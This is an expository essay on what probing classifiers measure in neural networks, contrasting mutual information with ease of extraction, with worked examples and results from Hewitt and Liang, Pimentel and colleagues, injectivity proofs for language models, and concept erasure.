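# Information content versus ease of extraction: what should a probe measure?

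## What a probe does and why its result is ambiguous

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers and passes it to the next. When the input is a sentence, a language model produces one such list, or vector, for every word at every layer, commonly with hundreds or thousands of entries. The vector at a given layer is the network's *representation* of the word at that layer. These numbers come from training rather than an engineer's design, and looking at them reveals very little. A researcher who wants to know whether a layer holds some *property* of the word, such as its part of speech, can train a second, much smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict the property from the representation alone.

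Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical probing experiment on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They passed sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which linguists have marked the grammar, through ELMo and kept the vector that its first layer produced for each word. The Treebank labels each word with its correct tag, one of 45 for noun, verb and so on. Hewitt and Liang trained the probe to predict these tags from the vectors on 39,832 sentences, then tested it on other sentences. ELMo's own *weights*, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stayed frozen, so training changed only the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

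Before training, the researcher chooses a *probe family*, the set of functions from which training will select one. For each tag, a linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds the products to get a score. It then converts the scores to probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more layers of intermediate units between the representation and the scores, and each layer sets negative values to zero. It can therefore express rules in which two numbers matter only in combination, which a linear probe cannot.

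Using vectors from ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 97.2% of part-of-speech tags right, and their MLP with one hidden layer got 97.3%. The layer may represent parts of speech in some orderly way. But the vectors could instead just identify the words, with the probe learning which tag usually goes with each word from about 950,000 labelled words. Hewitt and Liang built their control tasks, which give each word type a random label, to help distinguish these cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity as a classifier.

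Researchers have also disagreed about what a probe's score would mean even if the probe itself were reliable. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects the published interpretations. Some researchers took high accuracy to indicate the quality of the representation, while others took it to indicate how readable or extractable the information was. Some took low accuracy to mean that the property was absent, and others that it was present but not in a usable form. Belinkov notes that these terms were often used without precise definitions.

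### Measuring in bits

Accuracy is a coarse measure for resolving this ambiguity, because it counts correct answers without accounting for how much probability the probe assigned to them. Information theory provides a finer unit, the bit, and three quantities measured in bits.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a property is before anyone looks at the representation. For a property Y whose values y occur with probability p(y), it is

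H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among eight values has 3 bits. A binary property that takes the same value 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing the common value is usually right. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used 16 part-of-speech tags for English in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The entropy would be 4 bits if the tags were equally common, but with their actual frequencies it is 3.61 bits.

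*Mutual information* is the amount by which the representation R lowers that uncertainty:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R),

where H(Y|R) is the average entropy that remains once R is known. Suppose that Y is a fair coin, and that the representation settles its value in half of all cases and leaves it at fifty-fifty in the rest. Half a bit of uncertainty remains on average, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits. This is the quantity that the phrase *information content* will stand for from here on. Nothing in the formula mentions how anyone would get from R to Y.

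*Cross-entropy* is the quantity a researcher can measure. The probe assigns a probability to each possible value of the property, and the cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probe that always gives the correct value a probability of 0.8 scores 0.32 bits, and one that always answers fifty-fifty on a binary property scores 1 bit. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply, since a probe that gives the correct value a probability of 0.01 scores 6.6 bits on that example. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain the unit with two people. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and both have the same probe. The probe's cross-entropy, summed over the dataset, is the number of bits Alice has to send for Bob to recover every label.

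The three quantities fit together in one line:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + the probe's own error.

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones given R, and it is never negative. Subtracting the measured cross-entropy from the entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, ignoring noise from the finite test set. For English, Pimentel and colleagues' probes on the multilingual version of BERT, another language model from 2018, reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the mutual information is at least 3.38 bits.

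A probe's score is ambiguous because it gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation. Suppose a representation fully determines the outcome of a fair coin flip, and a probe always assigns probability 0.8 to the correct outcome. The measured cross-entropy is 0.32 bits, which gives an estimate of 0.68 bits of information when the true amount is 1 bit. The missing 0.32 bits might be due to a probe family that is too narrow, too few examples or careless training. But a representation that held only 0.68 bits could produce the same score with a perfect probe.

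### One bit stored three ways

The ambiguity remains even in an artificial example without noise. Suppose a representation is a string of ten independent coordinates, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that all 1,024 possible strings are equally likely. The property being probed has two equally likely values, and three networks store it differently.

- (a) The property equals the first coordinate.
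- (b) The property is the exclusive-or of the first two coordinates: it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.
- (c) The property comes from an arbitrary table with one row per string. Half of the 1,024 rows contain a 1 and half a 0, in no pattern whatever.

In (a), (b) and (c), the property has an entropy of 1 bit because its two values are equally likely. The string fully determines the property, so the remaining entropy is 0 and the information content is exactly 1 bit.

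A linear probe can recover the whole bit in (a). With a weight of 20 on the first coordinate, zero on the others, and a constant of −10, it gives the right value a probability above 0.9999. Larger weights bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

On (b) the same probe recovers nothing. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two coordinates. (The other eight have no bearing on the property, so weights on them do not help.) To succeed, the probe needs a low score for the matching strings 00 and 11 and a high score for the differing strings 01 and 10. But the scores of each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so any change that raises the total for one pair raises the total for the other equally. Since a confident mistake raises the cross-entropy more than an equally confident success lowers it, the best the probe can do is score every string zero. This gives each string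 a probability of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 1 bit, which, subtracted from the property's 1 bit of entropy, leaves 0. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a page of programming exercises, derives the same result for ordinary linear regression, where both weights are zero and the output is 0.5 for every input.

The linear probe's score of zero is measured in bits. A linear classifier that only has to name the likelier value can get three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75%, by answering 1 whenever either coordinate is 1. So even the finding that a linear probe "fails" on (b) depends on the scoring method.

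A slightly larger probe family can recover the whole bit from (b). An MLP with two hidden units can compute relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This expression equals the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ on all four combinations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that holds a property in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with it and still be of little use to a restricted family of predictors.

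Code (c) is difficult in a different way. It has no short formula, so seeing some rows gives almost no help in predicting the next. Voita and Titov note that sending one of K possible labels without a model takes log₂ K bits, or 1 bit for a binary property. The label of each new string therefore takes about one bit to send, and the label of a repeated string takes none, so filling in the table takes roughly 1,024 bits. (Knowing in advance that the table has equal numbers of zeros and ones reduces this by about five bits.) By comparison, if it is already known that a single coordinate carries the property, identifying which of the ten it is takes 3.3 bits, and identifying the right pair for an exclusive-or out of 45 takes 5.5.

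Because the bit is hard to extract from (c), a probe's result also depends on how much data the researcher has, even though the representation stays the same. After 100 random examples, a probe that memorises rows has seen about 9% of the strings, and it recovers 0.09 bits on average on fresh examples. After 1,000 examples it recovers 0.62 bits, and after 10,000 it recovers almost the full bit.

### The reader

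The three representations contain exactly the same amount of information about the property, but by almost any practical standard they do not encode it equally well. These two judgments differ because they assume different *readers*, where a reader is whatever has to recover the property from the representation. A reader could be a probe, the network's own later layers, or an outside program that monitors the network while it runs.

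Information content is defined for an ideal reader, who knows from the start exactly how the representation relates to the property (in (c), this reader already has the table) and has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows how far this is from the ordinary meaning of information, using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, even though they look like noise to an analyst without the key.

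Ease of extraction, by contrast, is defined only relative to a reader, so calling a property easy to extract assumes a reader even if none is mentioned. The order (a), (b), (c) holds for readers that handle single coordinates well. A probe family that contains only exclusive-ors of two different coordinates gets the full bit from (b) and nothing from (a), because no such exclusive-or carries any information about the first coordinate alone. A reader with the table built in can extract the property from (c) by looking up a row.

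Alain and Bengio chose linear probes because the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so the layers before it must produce a representation that a linear classifier can use. This argument is weaker in the middle of the network, where the representation feeds into a stack of nonlinear layers. Neither the amount of information a representation contains about a property nor how easily a probe can extract it is enough, on its own, to establish whether those layers use the property.

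In real networks, information content and ease of extraction can move in opposite directions. A theorem called the data processing inequality holds that computing on a signal can never increase its mutual information with anything else. Each layer therefore holds at most as much information about the correct label as the layer before it, and no layer holds more than the input pixels. Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes generally do better with depth. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers even before the network was trained, when its weights were still random. In ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The ResNet-50 result overstates the later layers' advantage, because Alain and Bengio shrank each layer to one number per channel before probing it, which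 leaves three numbers for a colour image and 2,048 for the last block. Six consecutive blocks in the middle make a fairer comparison because they have 1,024 channels each, and across those six the error still fell from 77% to 51%.

### How the dispute became explicit

Classifiers trained on word vectors go back at least to 2015, by Belinkov's account, and Alain and Bengio gave the linear probe its standard form in October 2016. Their paper already distinguished computational convenience from entropy, using a picture of a lion beside the same image written as hexadecimal digits, but this did not start a debate. For some years linear probes and MLPs were about equally popular, and in September 2019 Hewitt and Liang wrote that there was little consensus on how to design a probe. Their control tasks drew attention to how much a probe can learn by itself. In February 2020 Xu and colleagues defined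 information relative to a limited family of predictors, and in March Voita and Titov proposed using description length to measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. In April Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that probing should estimate mutual information and that the best probe is therefore the most accurate one, however complex, though they granted that ease of extraction deserved a rigorous definition. Papers from 2026 treat the distinction as established. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls information content and ease of extraction different objects, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asks researchers to distinguish whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it takes. However, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a field split between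 those who want the simplest probe and those who want the most expressive one.

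## The case for measuring information content

Researchers usually describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about a property. Pimentel and colleagues argue that mutual information is the natural measure of this. It is zero exactly when the representation and the property are statistically independent, and it stays the same under any reversible re-encoding of the representation, however badly it scrambles the numbers. If the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information, it follows mathematically that the right probe is the one that predicts best, even if it is a deep network. Most researchers at the time preferred simple probes because they thought a simple probe could find structure in a representation but could not learn the task by itself.

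### Why the best predictor is the right probe

Write p(Y|R) for the true probability of the property's value given the representation, and q(Y|R) for the probability that the probe assigns to it. Averaged over the data,

cross-entropy = average of −log₂ q(Y|R)

= average of −log₂ p(Y|R) + average of log₂ [p(Y|R) / q(Y|R)]

= H(Y|R) + KL(p‖q) ≥ H(Y|R).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the probe's own error from the previous section, which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives the lower bound:

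I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

The entropy of the labels, H(Y), does not depend on the probe, so a lower cross-entropy always gives a tighter lower bound on the information a representation holds about them. For example, English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. If a small probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, the representation holds at least 3.11 bits about the tag. If a larger probe reaches 0.3 bits, it holds at least 3.31. Both bounds are valid, but the larger probe is the better choice for measuring information content because its bound is tighter.

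Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Every probe has to learn the task, because it starts without a mapping from vectors to tags, and however much it learns, it cannot predict fresh examples better than the representation allows. For example, a probe may memorise that "the" is a determiner. To use this on a new sentence, it still has to identify the word from its vector, and the word's identity is information about its tag. Memorising is therefore a legitimate way to read a representation, which is why Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity, a score that penalises it.

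### Control functions and gain

A high bound leaves open where the information comes from. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a vector that did nothing except name its word would score well. To measure what the rest of the sentence contributes, Pimentel and colleagues compare the representation with a *control function* c(R), which is any function of the representation that serves as a baseline. By the data processing inequality, c(R) cannot hold more information about the property than R does. The difference is the *gain*:

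gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R).

Because the control c(R) depends only on R, the gain also equals the conditional mutual information I(Y;R | c(R)), which is the information the representation adds about Y once the control is known.

The controls in their experiments represent each word without the context of its sentence. BERT produces different vectors for *love* in "love is blind", where it is the subject, and in "greed can blind love", where it is the object. Each control uses the same vector for both. One control uses fastText vectors, which are learned from large amounts of text and take each word's spelling into account. The other uses one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, so the probe has to learn about every word from the probing data.

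The experiment covered eleven languages in Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated text. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. They kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The probes predicted either part-of-speech tags or dependency labels. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of two grammatically linked words and predicted the type of link, such as subject or object.

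| Language | Training words (tags) | Tags: BERT | Tags: fastText | Tags: gain | Dependency labels: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
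| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

The BERT and fastText columns give cross-entropies in bits. The gains are BERT's advantage over fastText, also in bits, and the brackets give each gain as a share of the property's entropy. Small mismatches come from rounding.

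Multilingual BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, with the largest gain, about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that word identity already determines most part-of-speech tags, which makes tagging a poor test of what a contextual representation adds. The 12% figure understates the dependency result because it is a share of all the initial uncertainty about the label. In English, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of what remained after fastText.

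Six of the part-of-speech gains are negative, which the data processing inequality forbids for true gains. What the experiment measures, however, is a difference between two cross-entropies, and each of them includes its own probe's error:

measured gain = true gain + error of the control's probe − error of BERT's probe.

If BERT's vectors are harder to learn from than fastText's, the measured gain can fall below zero. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, so, sampling noise aside, BERT's probe must have been at least 0.13 bits further from its ideal than fastText's probe was from its own. Pimentel and colleagues give this explanation and say they have no remedy. A later measure, Bayesian mutual information, is deliberately not bound by the data-processing inequality. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out that a cross-entropy is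 an upper bound on an entropy, and that the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the entropies. The simple estimate H(Y) − cross-entropy avoids this problem because H(Y) can be estimated directly from tag counts, which is easy with only 16 tags.

The two controls show how far the measurements differed from information content. Both fastText and one-hot vectors give different words different vectors, so in theory each holds exactly as much information about the tag as the word itself does. In Tamil, the probe on fastText vectors reached 0.47 bits and the probe on one-hot vectors 1.57. The gap of 1.1 bits comes entirely from ease of extraction. With 6,329 training words, a probe on one-hot vectors can do little more than guess the tag of a new word, while fastText places the new word near others from the training data.

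### A theorem that turns the argument on itself

Suppose that a network never gives two different sentences the same representation. Write R = f(S) for the sequence of vectors that it produces from the sentence S. Since no two sentences share a value of R, there is a function g that maps each R back to its sentence, so that g(f(S)) = S. Applying the data processing inequality first to f and then to g gives

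I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;f(S)) ≥ I(Y;g(f(S))) = I(Y;S).

The two ends are equal, so everything in between is too, and the representation holds exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. The proof does not depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as the network keeps sentences distinct, and to any reversible cipher.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that if probing means estimating mutual information, searching for syntax in a sentence's representations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. The gain is no better as a measure of the network. With perfect probes, it would equal I(Y;S | W), the information about Y that the sentence S adds once the word W is known. This is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every network that represents different sentences differently.

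Pimentel and colleagues argue for measuring information content, but they end by urging researchers to study ease of extraction instead of arguing about the size of probes. BERT may make the syntax in a string of words easier to extract. They do not define ease of extraction, and they warn that counting a probe's layers will not define it, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

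The same difficulty arose later in causal analysis, where researchers intervene on a network's representations to test whether it implements a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map between the network's representations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. The proof assumes mild conditions, including distinct representations in every layer. In the paper's experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

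### Does every input get a distinct representation?

This argument assumes that different sentences get different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, and random draws from a continuous distribution never coincide. But the assumption needs a separate justification, because a network computes its vectors rather than drawing them at random, and some of the steps it uses, such as normalisation, map many inputs to the same output when applied on their own.

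In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. These models read from left to right, so only the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word) depends on the whole prompt. They prove that if the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and training consists of any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one, all prompts up to the context limit have different last-token vectors in the final layer.

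In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a polynomial in one variable is either constantly zero or has finitely many roots. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility, and the researchers construct one in which the last position copies information from the first place where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume in weight space into a set of measure zero, so training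 preserves the separation. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

They also looked for collisions directly. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, no two had the same last-token vector in any model they tested. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

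The SIPIT algorithm recovers the text from the vectors. In a left-to-right model, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens one at a time. It runs candidates for the first token through the network until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. The number of trials for a prompt of T tokens is at most T times the vocabulary size, and gradients help choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3,900 seconds when candidates were tried in random order.

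SIPIT needs the network's weights and the vector at every position in a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Their proof does not cover BERT, which attends to text in both directions, although a similar argument may well apply.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried to recover text from the last vector alone. He froze each language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the input, using about 24 hours on one H100 processor. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the method recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts and 5% in 512-token texts. The 5% is barely above the 4.7% he got from small untrained networks. The method can do much better, since it recovered 77% of 512 tokens from an autoencoder, a network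 trained to reproduce its input.

Badger concludes that language model embeddings contain little information about their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues hold that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. These positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. Badger grants that practically every model gives distinct outputs on a finite set of inputs, but he calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse within the available computing budget. His percentages therefore measure ease of extraction for one kind of reader. They also illustrate that knowing an embedding has full information content is little help in predicting what a trained reader will recover.

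#### Finite precision

Pimentel and colleagues say they ignore the fact that computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. A GPT-2 Small vector has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or 15.6 bits per token, so there are more sequences of 787 tokens than possible vectors. Since the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, some sequences must share a vector. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of counting to prove that a transformer whose vectors have d numbers, radius r and precision ε can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts of length m. These counts show that the guarantee cannot be exact, but nearly all the sequences counted are gibberish, so it may still hold on real text.

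Repetitive text can make the last-token vector lose information in practice. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more produce arbitrarily close last-token vectors as the sequence grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, prompts asking how many ones a string contained gave nearly indistinguishable vectors at about 50 repeated digits. The vectors may still differ as real numbers, as the injectivity theorem requires, but once the difference falls below machine precision, the last vector no longer contains the exact count. In a related test of copying a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

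On ordinary text, different prompts usually keep distinct representations even after considerable rounding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the representations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the network's weights, not its representations. Von Strauss also notes that the proof that training preserves distinctness assumes an idealised, continuous version of training. The proof does not cover the finite precision of real training or the clipping of large updates that real training often uses.

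#### Pooling and single-word vectors

Researchers often probe something smaller than the network's full output. Pimentel and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors over the pieces of each word, which probably loses little information. Alain and Bengio averaged over whole channels, which loses far more, since any rearrangement of an image's pixels leaves its channel averages unchanged.

Single words in a left-to-right model are a more common case. The first vector is the same for "Love is blind" and "Love your neighbour", because the model computes it from the first word alone. *Love* is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, so the vector holds strictly less about the tag than the sentence does. The distinctness assumption, which covers the vector of every word in every sentence, was plausible for BERT but is false for the models that have largely replaced it. At best, each vector in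 such a model holds what the text up to that point holds. But distinctness is a safe assumption for the last-token vector of an ordinary text of moderate length, so we learn nothing about the network by measuring information content there.

### Where information content is still the right target

Measuring information content becomes useful again when a representation merges different inputs into one. Channel averages, coarse rounding and left-to-right reading all do this, so it makes sense to measure how much information about a property survives each of them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines a similar question for logits, the scores a language model uses to choose its next token. GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so the full list can preserve all the information in those numbers, but a service that shows users only the top few scores reveals much less.

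Information content is also the right quantity to measure for anyone who has to guard against every possible method of extraction. A company that deletes text but stores its representations cannot know what methods attackers will develop later, so the failure of today's probes is weak evidence that the text is safe. Nikolaou and colleagues argue on these grounds that stored representations are in effect the user's text and should be subject to the same data-protection duties.

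*Concept erasure* transforms representations so that they no longer reveal some attribute, such as a person's gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines erasure of a concept A from a representation X as perfect when the output Z = f(X) satisfies I(Z;A) = 0. Z then has the same distribution whatever the value of A, so seeing Z doesn't help anyone predict A better than knowing how common each value is. A constant output meets this condition but is useless, as *MUtE* (2026) points out, so the aim is to keep as much other information as possible. The most that can remain is H(X|A), the uncertainty about X once A is known. For example, suppose X takes eight equally likely values, four for women and four for men. It carries 3 bits, of which at most 2 can survive. Merging each of the women's values with a different one of the men's achieves this limit. *Principled Nonlinear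 Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a general condition for reaching the maximum: Z must be independent of A, and X must be exactly recoverable from Z and A together.

Erasure that only prevents a restricted class of probes from recovering a concept can leave the information about it intact. Linear erasure gives every group the same average representation, which makes a linear classifier useless. The groups in the exclusive-or code (b) from the previous section have equal averages without any erasure. Strings whose first two coordinates match average to (½, ½) on those coordinates, and so do strings whose first two coordinates differ. Yet a small MLP can recover the whole bit.

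Probes cannot certify perfect erasure, because they give only a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y;R). A probe that recovers nothing shows that I(Y;R) ≥ 0, which is true of every representation. Establishing absence would require an upper bound, and without assumptions about the data no finite sample can provide a useful one. Suppose the strings in code (c), the arbitrary table, had a hundred coordinates instead of ten. There would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, and a million random examples would almost certainly contain no repeats. If the labels come from a fixed table filled in by coin tosses, the string determines the label and the information content is 1 bit. If a new coin toss decides the label each time, the information content is 0. Without repeats, the examples look the same in both cases, so no method of analysis can distinguish them.

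McAllester and Stratos similarly use a second distribution that the sample cannot distinguish from the first to show that even lower bounds on mutual information are limited. If a method computes a lower bound from N examples and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with probability at least 96% its bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a million examples, that is 47 bits. The limit doesn't matter when probing for part of speech, which carries fewer than 4 bits. But samples alone cannot certify that a vector holds an entire 20-token GPT-2 prompt, which can carry up to 312 bits. That claim needs a proof about the network, such as the injectivity theorem.

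A guarantee that a representation contains no information about a concept has to come from how the representation is built. One option is to prove that its distribution is the same for every value of the concept, which is possible with the merged pairs of women's and men's values. A cruder option is to limit the number of values the representation can take, since its mutual information with the concept can't exceed its entropy. A representation with 16 possible values holds at most 4 bits about anything, whichever probe is trained on it.

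## The case for measuring ease of extraction

The layers of an image classifier cannot add information about the label, but they can rearrange it until the last layer can compute the label with weighted sums. The main argument for measuring ease of extraction is that this rearrangement is most of what the network does, and measuring only information content misses it.

Alain and Bengio concluded from their experiments with linear probes that neural networks distil computationally useful representations. Training puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard any separability in the earlier layers as a by-product, and were surprised at how regularly it increased with depth.

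The idea is older than probing. In the late 1980s, cognitive scientists argued about whether the mind represents beliefs and rules explicitly or implicitly. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) proposed that information is explicit if a system can retrieve it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. For example, the numeral 14351 makes it explicit that the number is odd, because checking the last digit is enough. The numeral also determines the number's prime factors, 113 and 127, but finding them takes much more computation.

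DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, made a similar argument about vision. Primates recognise objects in a fraction of a second, even though the objects' appearance varies enormously. DiCarlo and Cox trace the difficulty to the format of the brain's representation, which can leave objects "tangled", with no simple boundary between the responses to one object and the responses to others. The exclusive-or code (b) is a small example, since no straight line separates its matching strings from its differing ones.

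In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) describe a spectrum of views on what it means to encode a property, from pure information content to the geometry of the representation. They consider geometry more concrete, but caution that most intermediate layers are not trained to make a property linearly readable, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the network fails to encode it. They criticize the usual compromise, a moderately complex probe, more strongly because its score measures neither information nor structure cleanly. When they probed a language model throughout its training, the probes' results stayed fairly stable while the representations changed substantially.

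Simple probes may reveal whether information is arranged so that "downstream consumers" of the representation can easily use it, a point in their favour for which Pimentel and colleagues cite Saphra and Lopez. To measure this, a researcher has to decide what makes information hard to extract. The main proposals are to measure how much a probe can memorise, how well the best probe of a limited kind can do, or how many bits it takes to describe the labels and the probe together.

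### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang build a control task for part-of-speech tagging by drawing one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, with probabilities that match the tags' real frequencies. Every occurrence of the word gets that label, so *love* might count as a preposition in every sentence. To predict the labels, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize its label. It can do no better than chance on words absent from its training data. The probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on these random ones is its *selectivity*.

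| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small advantage on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity. Most of that capacity was unnecessary, since cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

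ELMo's two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer, which lets the probe gain more from memorising tags. They also ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the output had a selectivity of only 20.6, which suggests that it relied much more on word identity than the probe on ELMo's second layer did. Its accuracy was 96.3%, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to add almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

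#### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language. They also object that control tasks do not resemble language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns a word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

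The MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate cues for plurals and proper nouns in a way that ELMo had not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead researchers overall.

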